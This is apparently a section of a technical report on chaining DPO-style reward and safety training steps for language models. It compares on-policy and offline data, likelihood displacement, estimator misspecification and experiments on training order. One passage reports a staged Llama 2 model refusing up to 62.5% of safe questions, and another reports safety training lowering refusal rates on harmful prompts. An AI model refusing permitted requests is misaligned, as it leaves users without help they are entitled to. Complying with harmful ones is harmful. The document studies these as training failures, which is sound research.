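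The online runs generally won more comparisons than the offline runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their peak performance was higher on all four datasets, even though Tang and colleagues tuned the settings of only the offline runs. The difference in peak performance was smaller for harmlessness than for helpfulness or summarization, so the safety step of a chain may gain less from online data than the helpfulness results suggest.

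Tang and colleagues then tested coverage as an explanation. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a policy offline on them. The shuffled data contained the same responses and labels, but training on them closed little of the gap on three of the four datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Statistical theories of coverage cannot explain this effect of order, because the policy that best fits a dataset does not depend on the order of the examples. Some of the online advantage must come from how optimization proceeds when the data change along with the policy.

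Better responses did not help much either. When Tang and colleagues used the final, strong online policies to generate the offline pairs, the trained model's win rate stayed low. Data from a model close to the starting policy did help. For a safety step, this favours pairs that resemble the output of $\pi_r$ over pairs from a more capable but different model.

Later work mostly supports the advantage of online data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), online runs did better than offline runs that used the same DPO optimizer and regularizer and differed only in their data. According to the paper, adding a reverse KL penalty to offline DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap without closing it. In *LIONs* (2024), a model trained on 10,000 offline pairs and then on one online round of 10,000 samples performed about as well on a chat benchmark as a model trained with offline DPO on 100,000 pairs.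 The online round did little for scores on tests of knowledge and core skills, plausibly because a model's own answers are unlikely to teach it new facts.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain the advantage of on-policy data statistically. In their model, scores are linear in known features, and a coverage number $C$ compares how much the features vary under the target policy and under the policy that generates the data. Any method that learns only from a fixed policy's pairs needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target. On-policy DPO first needs about $C$ comparisons to move closer to the target. The next batch is more informative because it comes from a policy with better coverage. The total is about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$,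 where $R$ is an upper bound on the distance to the target. With $C = 1000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, on-policy DPO needs roughly 4,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

Their experiments agree with the direction of this result, but the factor is smaller. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an existing reward model as the judge and measured length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The original model scored 32.0%, and three passes of off-policy DPO over fixed data raised this to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so it did better than off-policy DPO only from the second round.

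### Fresh samples from the reward-aligned model

These results suggest sampling new pairs from $\pi_r$ before the safety step and having annotators or a safety model label them. The results come from training on a single objective, so applying them to a two-step chain is an inference. New pairs would cover the responses that the reward step made common, such as the answer style that rose from one in 10,000 to 9%. They would also make the estimate of $g$ most accurate where $\pi_r$ puts most of its probability.

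However, the final policy may put its probability elsewhere. In the three-response example, it refuses 19% of the time, while $\pi_r$ refuses 7% and the original model 20%. Of 100 pairs from $\pi_r$, only about 10 would compare the harmful answer with the refusal, and about 56 would contain the same response twice. Of 100 pairs from the original model, about 20 would make that comparison, and 38 would contain the same response twice. The original model's data are more useful here because the safety step partly reverses the reward step.

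Mixing old and new pairs is a reasonable response to this. Kim and colleagues analyse a version in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on $C$. Computing the fixed distribution requires optimizing over possible responses to every prompt, which is not feasible for text. The result still supports keeping some deliberately varied data. For a safety step, this could mean including refusals and cautious answers that $\pi_r$ seldom gives.

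One batch from $\pi_r$ also goes out of date once the safety step moves the policy, so the developer may want to sample again from the partly trained model. But the reference must remain $\pi_r$ in every round. If it is updated to the latest policy, the tilts add up, as they do in repeated reward steps, and two exact rounds double the safety weight. Kim and colleagues warn of this compounding. In their experiments, REBEL, which updates its reference this way, peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracted the reward already learned was still improving in the fifth round.

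New safety pairs cannot correct errors from the reward step. If $\hat r$ overrates a kind of answer, the reference contains that error, and safety labels affect it only if the answer is also unsafe. Sampling the new pairs from the trained first-step model can also make these errors harder to detect. If unanimous reward labels have driven refusals close to zero, the pairs will contain almost no refusals for annotators to prefer. The developer then needs to get refusals from another source or stop the first step before it eliminates them.

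## What imperfect direct preference optimizers do to the equality

Two DPO runs can miss the combined optimum even with plenty of well-chosen comparisons. The equality assumes that the second step maximizes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, where the penalty averages over every response the policy might give. DPO minimizes a different function, which leads to the same policy only if the network can represent the tilt and training finds it.

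### A penalty that covers only the training pairs

In the safety step, the policy enters the DPO loss only through the margin

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}$$

of each training pair. As the last section showed, an error shared by both responses cancels, so the loss does not register probability that moves to other responses, however far this takes the policy from $\pi_r$.

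Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the usual derivation still gives the DPO loss when the KL divergence is replaced with a much weaker penalty, a sum over only the responses in the dataset. This sum does not penalize moving probability to responses outside the dataset. If one of those responses scores at least as high as the responses in the dataset, the optimal policy gives every response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

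In the three-response example, if the safety pairs compare only the harmful answer A and the safe answer B, the optimum under the restricted penalty gives A, B and the refusal C probabilities of 0.033, 0.079 and 0.888. The model then refuses 89% of the time instead of 19%, even though the DPO loss is at its minimum. Adding pairs that include C would prevent this here, but with text, almost every possible response is outside the dataset.

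Real models rarely end up at such extremes, because training starts from $\pi_r$ and changes parameters that all responses and prompts share. The model's behavior outside the training pairs then depends on how the network generalizes. Song and colleagues give an example in which generalization helps. Three responses are described by two features, and the second response lies halfway between the first and the third. Suppose they start out equally likely and DPO makes the second four times as likely as the first. The third then becomes sixteen times as likely as the first, and the probabilities end at 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. This is correct if the score is linear in the features. If the third response only resembles the safer one in style, the same generalization makes a harmful answer more likely.

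There is some evidence that the missing penalty matters for models that have already gone through alignment. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat preferences. Its average on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO, but only to 8.09 when they added a KL penalty on fresh samples. Both versions improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, so DPO had learned from its data even though its MT-Bench score fell.

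Pipano and colleagues propose a different remedy, SquaredPO, which replaces the function $t \log t$ behind the KL penalty with $(\log t)^2/2$. The effective penalty on a response then grows stronger as its probability falls. It performed competitively with DPO, but two SquaredPO steps would have a different target from one combined step even with perfect optimization, because KL is the only smooth f-divergence for which successive tilts multiply.

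### Stopping before the minimum

Developers usually stop DPO after one or a few passes over the data, which partly makes up for the missing penalty by limiting how far the parameters move. It also changes the tilt. Write $b = \beta/\lambda$ for the penalty strength of the safety step, and $\Delta g$ for the true score difference in a pair. The average push on the margin $m$ is proportional to

$$\sigma(\Delta g) - \sigma(b\,m),$$

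and it vanishes at the correct margin, $m = \Delta g / b$. At the start, $m = 0$, and the push is 0.23 for a score difference of 1 and 0.49 for a difference of 5. The larger difference should end with five times the margin, but it initially grows only about twice as fast. Stopping early therefore compresses large differences in safety, and the result isn't a tilt by any fixed multiple of $g$.

The effect is strongest when the penalty is weak. At $b = 0.01$, a score difference of 1 requires a margin of 100, which means changing the relative probability by a factor of $e^{100}$. A short run is unlikely to reach that margin, so the nominal weight $\lambda$ is a poor guide to the effective weight after training. If the reward run also stopped early, its model has learned too little of the reward, and the safety step then has a weight greater than $\lambda$ relative to the reward.

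### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected response even more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both probabilities fall on test data as well as on the training pairs. Displacement does no harm if the probability goes to equally good responses, as in Song and colleagues' example. It is likely to do more harm where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning.

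Earlier researchers attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity or to the presence of many training examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues showed that neither is necessary by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

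The geometry of the network explains this. A language model represents the context and each token as vectors, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the context vector. Training on a pair moves the context vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. In a simplified example, "Yes" is at 1 on a line, "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the positive direction, which is also toward "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, a move of 1.5 changes them to 0.70, 0.30 and less than 0.01. The loss falls because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely token.

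A chained reference does not prevent this. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\,b\,\sigma(-b\,m)\; \nabla_\theta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The reference model appears only in $m$, which sets the size of the push. The policy alone determines the direction of the push and where the displaced probability goes.

Razin and colleagues' main experiment closely resembles a safety step. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were already moderately aligned, then ran DPO on each model with refusals as the preferred answers. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training had no helpfulness objective to explain the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs compared two similar responses,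 like "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered refusal rates.

This complicates the advice to sample new safety pairs from the reward-aligned model. Such pairs match the policy, but an aligned model often gives two answers of the same kind. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the context vectors along each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. A version normalized for response length identified the pairs that harmed training. Keeping only the 5% of pairs that were least similar raised refusal rates above their starting level, and by more than adding an imitation loss on the preferred answers did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. For a safety step, a few pairs that set a refusal against a harmful answer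 may therefore be more useful than many pairs of near-duplicates.

Pushing down rejected responses can also concentrate probability on outputs that were already likely, a side effect that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) and other papers call squeezing. Once the two responses in a pair diverge, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response's next token in a context that the preferred response never reaches. The softmax gradient raises the logits of the other tokens there in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains most. Preferred, rejected and unrelated responses can all become less likely as a result. After a reward step, the most likely outputs are those with high reward. A safety pair that rejects an already rare answer could therefore make those outputs even more likely, including harmful ones, though I know of no experiment that isolates this effect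 in a chain of training steps.

Several remedies address these effects. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the gradient on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a regularization term that keeps preferred responses about as likely as before. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes only the optimizer and leaves the target the same, so it is the easiest of the three to reconcile with the equality.

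### Networks that cannot represent the tilt

A restricted network was harmless in the second step as long as that step maximized the penalized objective and started from the exact $\pi_r$. With DPO this protection disappears. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO with unlimited data finds the implicit reward that minimizes

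$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n(y_1, y_2)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^\star(y_1 \succ y_2) \,\|\, p_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2)\big),$$

where $n$ counts how often the dataset compares two responses, $p^\star$ is the true preference probability and $p_\theta$ is the one that the policy implies. If the network can express the true score, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts decide which errors the network makes.

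In their example, three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one adjustable number. When most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the second response, which is the best, less likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. Maximizing the penalized objective with the true reward could not lower the average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged would score higher.

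The one-parameter model from the section on conditions behaves the same way. In that model, a larger $\theta$ favours B over A. The table shows where the reward step ends.

| Reward step | $\theta$ | A: harmful | B: helpful, safe | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best penalized reward | −0.517 | 0.689 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | −1.386 | 0.879 | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | −0.347 | 0.632 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
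| DPO, nearly all pairs B and C | 0.693 | 0.238 | 0.571 | 0.190 |

Suppose the reward pairs mostly compare A with C, and the safety pairs mostly compare A with B. The safety run multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by eight, exactly matching its labels, and ends with probabilities of 0.632, 0.190 and 0.179. Each run fits its own data almost perfectly, but the harmful answer is more than twice as likely as in the combined optimum, even though this model can represent that optimum.

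Most of this error comes from the reference. Even a perfect safety step only reweights the model from the first run. If that run ends at $\hat\pi_r \propto \pi_r\, e^{\varepsilon(x,y)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, the final policy contains the same factor $e^{\varepsilon}$. The safety loss contains neither the reward data nor the original reference, so no term pushes $\varepsilon$ towards zero. Removing the error would raise the loss on pairs where $\varepsilon$ differs between the two responses, because the loss treats any change relative to $\hat\pi_r$ as a difference in safety. The same holds for errors from early stopping and likelihood displacement in the first run.

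Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's implicit reward, restricted so that it doesn't affect the penalized optimum near the reference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general chat preferences and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. But their theory requires a strong penalty, so it offers the least assurance for a safety step with a large $\lambda$.

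Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) ask in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* when DPO matches two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. With unlimited data and exact optimization, the answer depends on which model is too weak:

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
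| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, collecting preference pairs online does not always close DPO's gap. Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they instead gave RLHF a poor reward model.

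They also explain why the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak part. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to learn the long-term value of each token. That value also depends on how the reference model would continue the text. A simple safety rule can therefore become a complicated function of tokens, and a faulty first step changes that function.

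### References that favour the rejected response

The reward step may promote responses that safety annotators reject, so the safety step often starts from a model that assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies such pairs. Let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, under the reference and the policy. The weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(-b(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. With $b = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$, the weight has fallen to 0.12, although the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

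Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. A better reference helps only partly. A Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of the pairs in a common dataset. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, sets negative values of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero. In one comparison, this raised the policy's accuracy in ordering evaluation pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO.

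In two-step training, though, the fading gradient is not in itself a defect, because the combined optimum may rank a less safe answer higher if its reward is high enough. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, A should remain more likely than B, at 0.469 against 0.398. A loss that kept raising B's probability relative to A's until B was more likely would move the model past the chosen trade-off between reward and safety.

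Hybrid-DPO also removes part of the reward. For the equally safe answers B and C, DPO keeps the 3 to 1 ratio from the reward step. Hybrid-DPO keeps the reference when B wins a comparison but discards it when C wins. Fitted to this pair alone, it reduces the ratio to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7 to 1. The weak gradient does cause harm when the reward step has overshot. DPO then adds the correct safety shift to an inflated preference for the harmful answer and stops, which again leaves the inherited error $\varepsilon$.

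### Why KTO need not reach the tilt

Wachi and colleagues also allow Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) in either step. They say that changing the reference and penalty strength works for KTO as it does for DPO, because both use the closed form of the optimum. The resulting loss is usable, but its minimum is generally not the tilt.

For a safety step, define

$$u(x,y) = b \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)} - \nu, \qquad \nu = b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

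With equal weights, Wachi and colleagues give KTO's loss as $1 - \sigma(u)$ for a response marked desirable and $1 - \sigma(-u)$ for one marked undesirable. If annotators mark a response desirable with probability $p$, its average loss is

$$p\,(1 - \sigma(u)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p + (1 - 2p)\,\sigma(u).$$

This loss keeps falling as $u$ increases when $p$ is above one half, and as $u$ decreases when $p$ is below one half. In either case, no finite $u$ minimizes it, so approval rates of 51% and 99% both favor increasing $u$ without limit. The logarithmic loss in DPO, by contrast, has its minimum where the predicted probability equals the true one.

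Suppose annotators approve of A 30% of the time and of B and C 90% of the time. If each update treats $\nu$ as fixed, the loss is lowest when A has zero probability, for every positive $\lambda$. The split between B and C then depends on how often each appears in the data. Real runs stop well before reaching this minimum, partly because $\sigma(u)$ flattens as $u$ moves away from zero, but where they stop depends on the optimizer. A larger divergence raises the loss on desirable responses and lowers it on undesirable ones, so $\nu$ is not a KL penalty.

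SACPO's error bounds do not fill this gap, because for unpaired labels they assume a maximum likelihood estimate of the score, which KTO does not compute. A KTO safety step also did clearly worse than a DPO one in Wachi and colleagues' experiments, though they could only guess why.

### Reinforcement learning as the second step

A developer can instead train a safety model on the comparisons and use reinforcement learning to maximize $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_r)$. Computing the KL penalty on the policy's own responses restores the term that DPO lacks. It also restores the protection for restricted networks, because reinforcement learning optimizes the objective used in the proof.

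The resulting guarantee can be loose. For a safety step with scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta/\lambda = 0.1$, Song and colleagues' bound limits the divergence from $\hat\pi_r$ to 20, which still allows large changes.

Better evidence comes from measurements of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training methods on science questions. Two on-policy methods matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning and SimPO with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model, and that divergence predicted how much the models forgot. One of the on-policy methods used no negative examples, which suggests that the divergence was smaller because the models trained on their own outputs.

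*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than other algorithmic choices. Models trained with supervised learning also forgot much less when the training responses were regenerated at every epoch, but responses sampled once from the initial model were not enough. A safety step that samples from $\pi_r$ only at the start may therefore miss much of the benefit. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), aligned models lost both helpfulness and safety as later training on school mathematics moved them further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

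These results make reinforcement learning a reasonable choice for the second step, but the support is indirect. The offline methods in *RL's Razor* had no chained reference, and training on mathematics and science questions differs from safety training.

Reinforcement learning also inherits the first step's errors. In the one-parameter example, an exact safety step after the faulty reward run leaves the harmful answer at 0.593, only slightly below DPO's 0.632 and far above the 0.313 that the same step reaches after the best available reward step. The safety model also has its own errors, which the policy may learn to exploit. Shi and colleagues' results favour DPO when that model is poor and the policy is flexible.

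Finally, the penalty covers all responses, but only for prompts used in training. If these are mostly dangerous requests, training can still change how the model answers ordinary ones, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. Adding ordinary prompts to the training set, with only the KL penalty applied to them, would counter this without any new labels. When all the likely answers to a prompt are equally safe, the correct second-step policy is $\hat\pi_r$.

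## Experiments that train in stages

In practice, training in stages uses finite data and imperfect optimizers, so only experiments can show how far the result is from the combined optimum. Several groups have trained language models this way, usually to find out whether the second stage damages what the model learned in the first. Most of these experiments lack the comparison needed to tell whether training in two steps equals training in one.

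### What a fair test needs

The most common finding is that the first objective's score falls during the second step. The score can also fall when the steps are exact, as in the three-response example, so a drop is evidence against the equality only if it is larger than the drop in a combined run.

The most direct test is therefore to compare the chain with a jointly trained control. Both start from the same model. The control trains on $r + \lambda g$ at strength $\beta$, while the chain trains at $\beta$ and then at $\beta/\lambda$, using the first step's model as the reference for the second. For DPO, the control needs comparisons ranked by the combined reward. Researchers can generate these with existing reward and safety models, and use the same two models to label the chain's separate datasets. MODPO with an implicit margin can't serve as the control, because its loss is identical to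 the loss in the chain's second step.

A test that takes less compute is to swap the order of the steps while each dataset keeps its own penalty strength. It is weaker because both orders may miss the combined optimum in the same way.

A third test uses only log-probabilities, so it needs no judge and no sampling. Let $\pi_{\lambda g}$ be the original model trained on safety alone, at the strength used in the chain. The exact final policy is proportional to $\pi_r\,\pi_{\lambda g}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any fixed pair of responses, the chain's log-probability margin should therefore equal the sum of the two single-objective models' margins, with all three measured relative to the original model.

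All three tests need repeated runs, because two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds also give different models. A difference between chain and control, or between orders, is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the difference between seeds.

### One matched pair in the SACPO experiments

Wachi and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with more than 30,000 expert evaluations in which annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each step ran for three passes over the data and took about an hour on eight GPUs. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, using 129 harmless prompts to judge helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts to judge harmlessness. Safe RLHF had used the same adversarial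 prompts for both. Wachi and colleagues switched to separate prompts after noticing that safe models received higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought the answers deserved.

The table gives the win rates against the starting model. The strengths are the DPO penalty strengths for each dataset, whichever came first.

| Training | Strength, helpfulness | Strength, safety | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
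|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (joint) | – | – | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.1 | – | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| Safety only | – | 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.811 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.572 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.722 | 0.697 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.627 | 0.793 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.672 | 0.807 |
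| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.672 | 0.738 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.638 | 0.761 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.428 | 0.696 |

Only one setting, 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety, appears in both orders. With helpfulness first, the win rates are 0.627 and 0.793, and with safety first they are 0.672 and 0.807. Identifying this pair takes care because the published results label two of the safety-first runs 0.05. The paper's parameter list gives 0.1 for the second of these, so its 0.05 label is almost certainly a misprint.

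The gaps between the orders are 4.5 and 1.4 percentage points. Wachi and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point or less for these runs, but these deviations come from asking GPT-4 to judge the same models three times, so they leave out variation from training runs and from the choice of prompts. With 129 and 83 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about four points. The two orders therefore agree within the precision of this experiment, which could easily have missed a difference of five points.

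At the matched setting, the safety step lowered the helpfulness win rate from 0.792 to 0.627, close to the 0.605 of the model trained on safety alone. This is consistent with the exact theory, because the strengths at that setting give safety ten times the weight of the reward.

The other safety-first runs provide better evidence that something went wrong. They all use the same safety strength, so lowering the helpfulness strength only gives the reward more weight. In the exact theory, the average reward can't fall as its weight rises, for the same reason that average safety can't fall as $\lambda$ rises. Yet the helpfulness win rate fell from 0.672 at a strength of 0.1 to 0.428 at 0.01, worse than the original model. Harmlessness at 0.01 also varied by 0.074 between judgings, far more than anywhere else.

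Wachi and colleagues discussed the poor result at 0.01 as an effect of training order. The helpfulness-first run with the same second-step strength is not a matched comparison, because its target gives the reward a tenth of the weight that the safety-first target does. But the extra weight should have made the safety-first model more helpful, so the difference in targets cannot explain the failure. The reward learned from the data may still have kept rising while GPT-4's evaluations of the answers got worse.

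Replacing DPO with KTO in the safety step failed. After a DPO helpfulness step, KTO brought the harmlessness win rate to 0.530 at best. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the model was worse than the original on both helpfulness (0.498) and harmlessness (0.454). Too little training probably wasn't the cause, since weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 made harmlessness worse. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuited to safety alignment. KTO did work well as the first step. Following it with DPO for safety, at a penalty strength of 0.01, gave the highest harmlessness win rate of all, 0.856, with 0.595 for helpfulness.

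P-SACPO, which averages the parameters of the helpful model and an over-safe one, scored better than most of the trained chains. Giving the over-safe model weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 produced helpfulness win rates of 0.798, 0.787 and 0.764 and harmlessness win rates of 0.545, 0.651 and 0.768. If averaging parameters produced an exact geometric mixture of the two models, a weight of 0.75 would correspond to a safety step at a strength of about 0.013. The trained chains on either side of that value, at 0.01 and 0.025, had lower helpfulness win rates of 0.627 and 0.685 and slightly higher harmlessness. Averaging may have undone some damage that the weakly penalized safety run caused beyond the intended shift toward safety.

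Averaging the helpfulness-only and safety-only models worked less well than P-SACPO. One such mixture had about the same helpfulness as P-SACPO's safest mixture, 0.759, but a harmlessness win rate of only 0.617. A possible reason, based on the exact theory, is that averaging those two models weakens both tilts, whereas both of the models that P-SACPO averages contain the reward at full strength.

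Wachi and colleagues also applied the two steps to Llama 2, with a different dataset, and to Pythia-6.9B. In both cases the helpfulness step made the model less harmless, and the safety step more than reversed this. The safety step slightly lowered helpfulness for Llama 2 and slightly raised it for Pythia, so a second step does not always reduce performance on the first objective.

None of these experiments compares staged training with a matched joint run. SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both measures at several settings, but the two methods use different learning algorithms and set $\lambda$ differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that its own joint method, which uses reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty on unsafe responses, outperformed SACPO. On 1,172 prompts, the two methods gave similar numbers of safe answers, but the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.62 for the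 joint method and 0.43 for SACPO. The paper did not match the penalties, and it measured safety with the joint method's own cost model. Du and colleagues report that their method outperforms SACPO and is comparable to P-SACPO. Since their loss equals SACPO's for a fixed $\lambda$, any real advantage must come from the choice of $\lambda$ or the way training proceeds.

### Four objectives that do not conflict

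Helpfulness and safety conflict, so it is hard to tell a legitimate trade-off from a failure. Lou and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial test. They took 10,000 preference pairs and defined four objectives, each rewarding a different special token. In the pairs for a given objective, the preferred response contains that objective's token. Each of the other three tokens has a 10% probability of appearing in any response, preferred or rejected.

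They then trained a model on the four objectives in turn, with one pass for each, and counted how often its responses contained each token. Plain sequential DPO is the chain of training steps that this report discusses throughout, and SPO adds a term for the earlier rewards.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
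| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |

A response can contain all four tokens, so the combined optimum satisfies all four objectives. The comparisons for token 4 contain no evidence against the other three. An exact fourth step would multiply the probability of every response containing token 4 by the same factor, whether or not it also contained token 1, so token 1 would stay as common among those responses as before. Since plain DPO taught the last token almost perfectly, the model presumably learned the first one well too and then lost it in later steps. A trade-off between objectives can't explain that loss, which makes this the clearest published failure of a plain chain.

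Poor coverage is a likely cause. If the extra tokens were drawn independently, only about one response in a thousand in the last dataset contained all three earlier tokens. The chain should end on responses with all four tokens, but its final dataset contains hardly any.

SPO's success is harder to explain. Its extra term depends on how the earlier rewards differ between the two responses in a pair. If both responses received the same extra tokens, the earlier tokens contribute nothing to that difference, and SPO's loss should be close to plain DPO's. Even if each response received its tokens separately, only 18% of pairs would differ in a given earlier token. Such a small term could still matter by changing the course of training, but repeating the experiment with several seeds would help show whether the result holds.

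Lou and colleagues also tested for unnecessary refusals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on helpfulness for two passes, then on harmlessness for five, and asked it 200 safe questions after each harmlessness pass. The model trained with the plain chain refused 62.5% of them after the first pass, 30.5% after the second and 46.0% after the fifth, while the model trained with SPO refused none after any pass.

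The harmlessness data for this experiment had been altered to include refusals that are completely harmless but unhelpful, so that the two objectives would conflict. A safety score trained on such data favours refusing, and the model may learn to refuse safe questions as well. Joint training on the same data might also have produced a model that refuses many safe questions, so the result shows that staged training produced a bad assistant here, but not that it missed the optimum of the combined objective. However, the refusal rate changed erratically during training, which suggests that the final policy depended on when training stopped.

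SPO beat the plain chain mainly on whichever objective came first. On the altered data, with helpfulness first, the 7-billion-parameter SPO model won 81.5% and 78.0% of comparisons on two sets of helpfulness questions, but only 41.9% and 40.5% on two sets of harmlessness questions. On the original data, with harmlessness first, it won about 77% and 76% on harmlessness, and 53% and 56% on helpfulness. We would expect this pattern because SPO's target gives the first reward a weight of 1.1. If one response scores a point higher than another on that reward, the extra 0.1 multiplies its relative probability by $e$ (about 2.7) at $\beta = 0.1$. SPO can therefore win these comparisons even if the plain chain reaches its own target.

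The 13-billion-parameter plain chain did worse. After training on the altered data, it always gave extremely simple, harmless answers. It lost to SPO even on the harmlessness questions, where the score also counted understanding of the user's intent and quality of language.

The effect was much weaker with four real objectives. Lou and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity in turn, using HelpSteer2 annotations. SPO won 57.3%, 55.3%, 57.6% and 49.4% of comparisons with the plain chain on these objectives, respectively. If the plain chain had forgotten the first three as completely as it forgot the tokens, SPO should have won by far more.

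Lou and colleagues also tried a form of joint training, running DPO once on a dataset that merges the two rankings. SPO did better in every comparison. But in the merged ranking, harmlessness always came first and pairs of harmless responses were ordered at random, which discards most of the information about helpfulness. No weighted sum of the two scores corresponds to that ranking, so this run can't serve as the missing control.

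### Both orders at equal strength

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran the best available test of training order in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives in sequence, in both orders in each of four settings. The settings were helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2, helpfulness and harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, and instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback. They updated only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small added matrices that amount to about 1% of the model's parameters.

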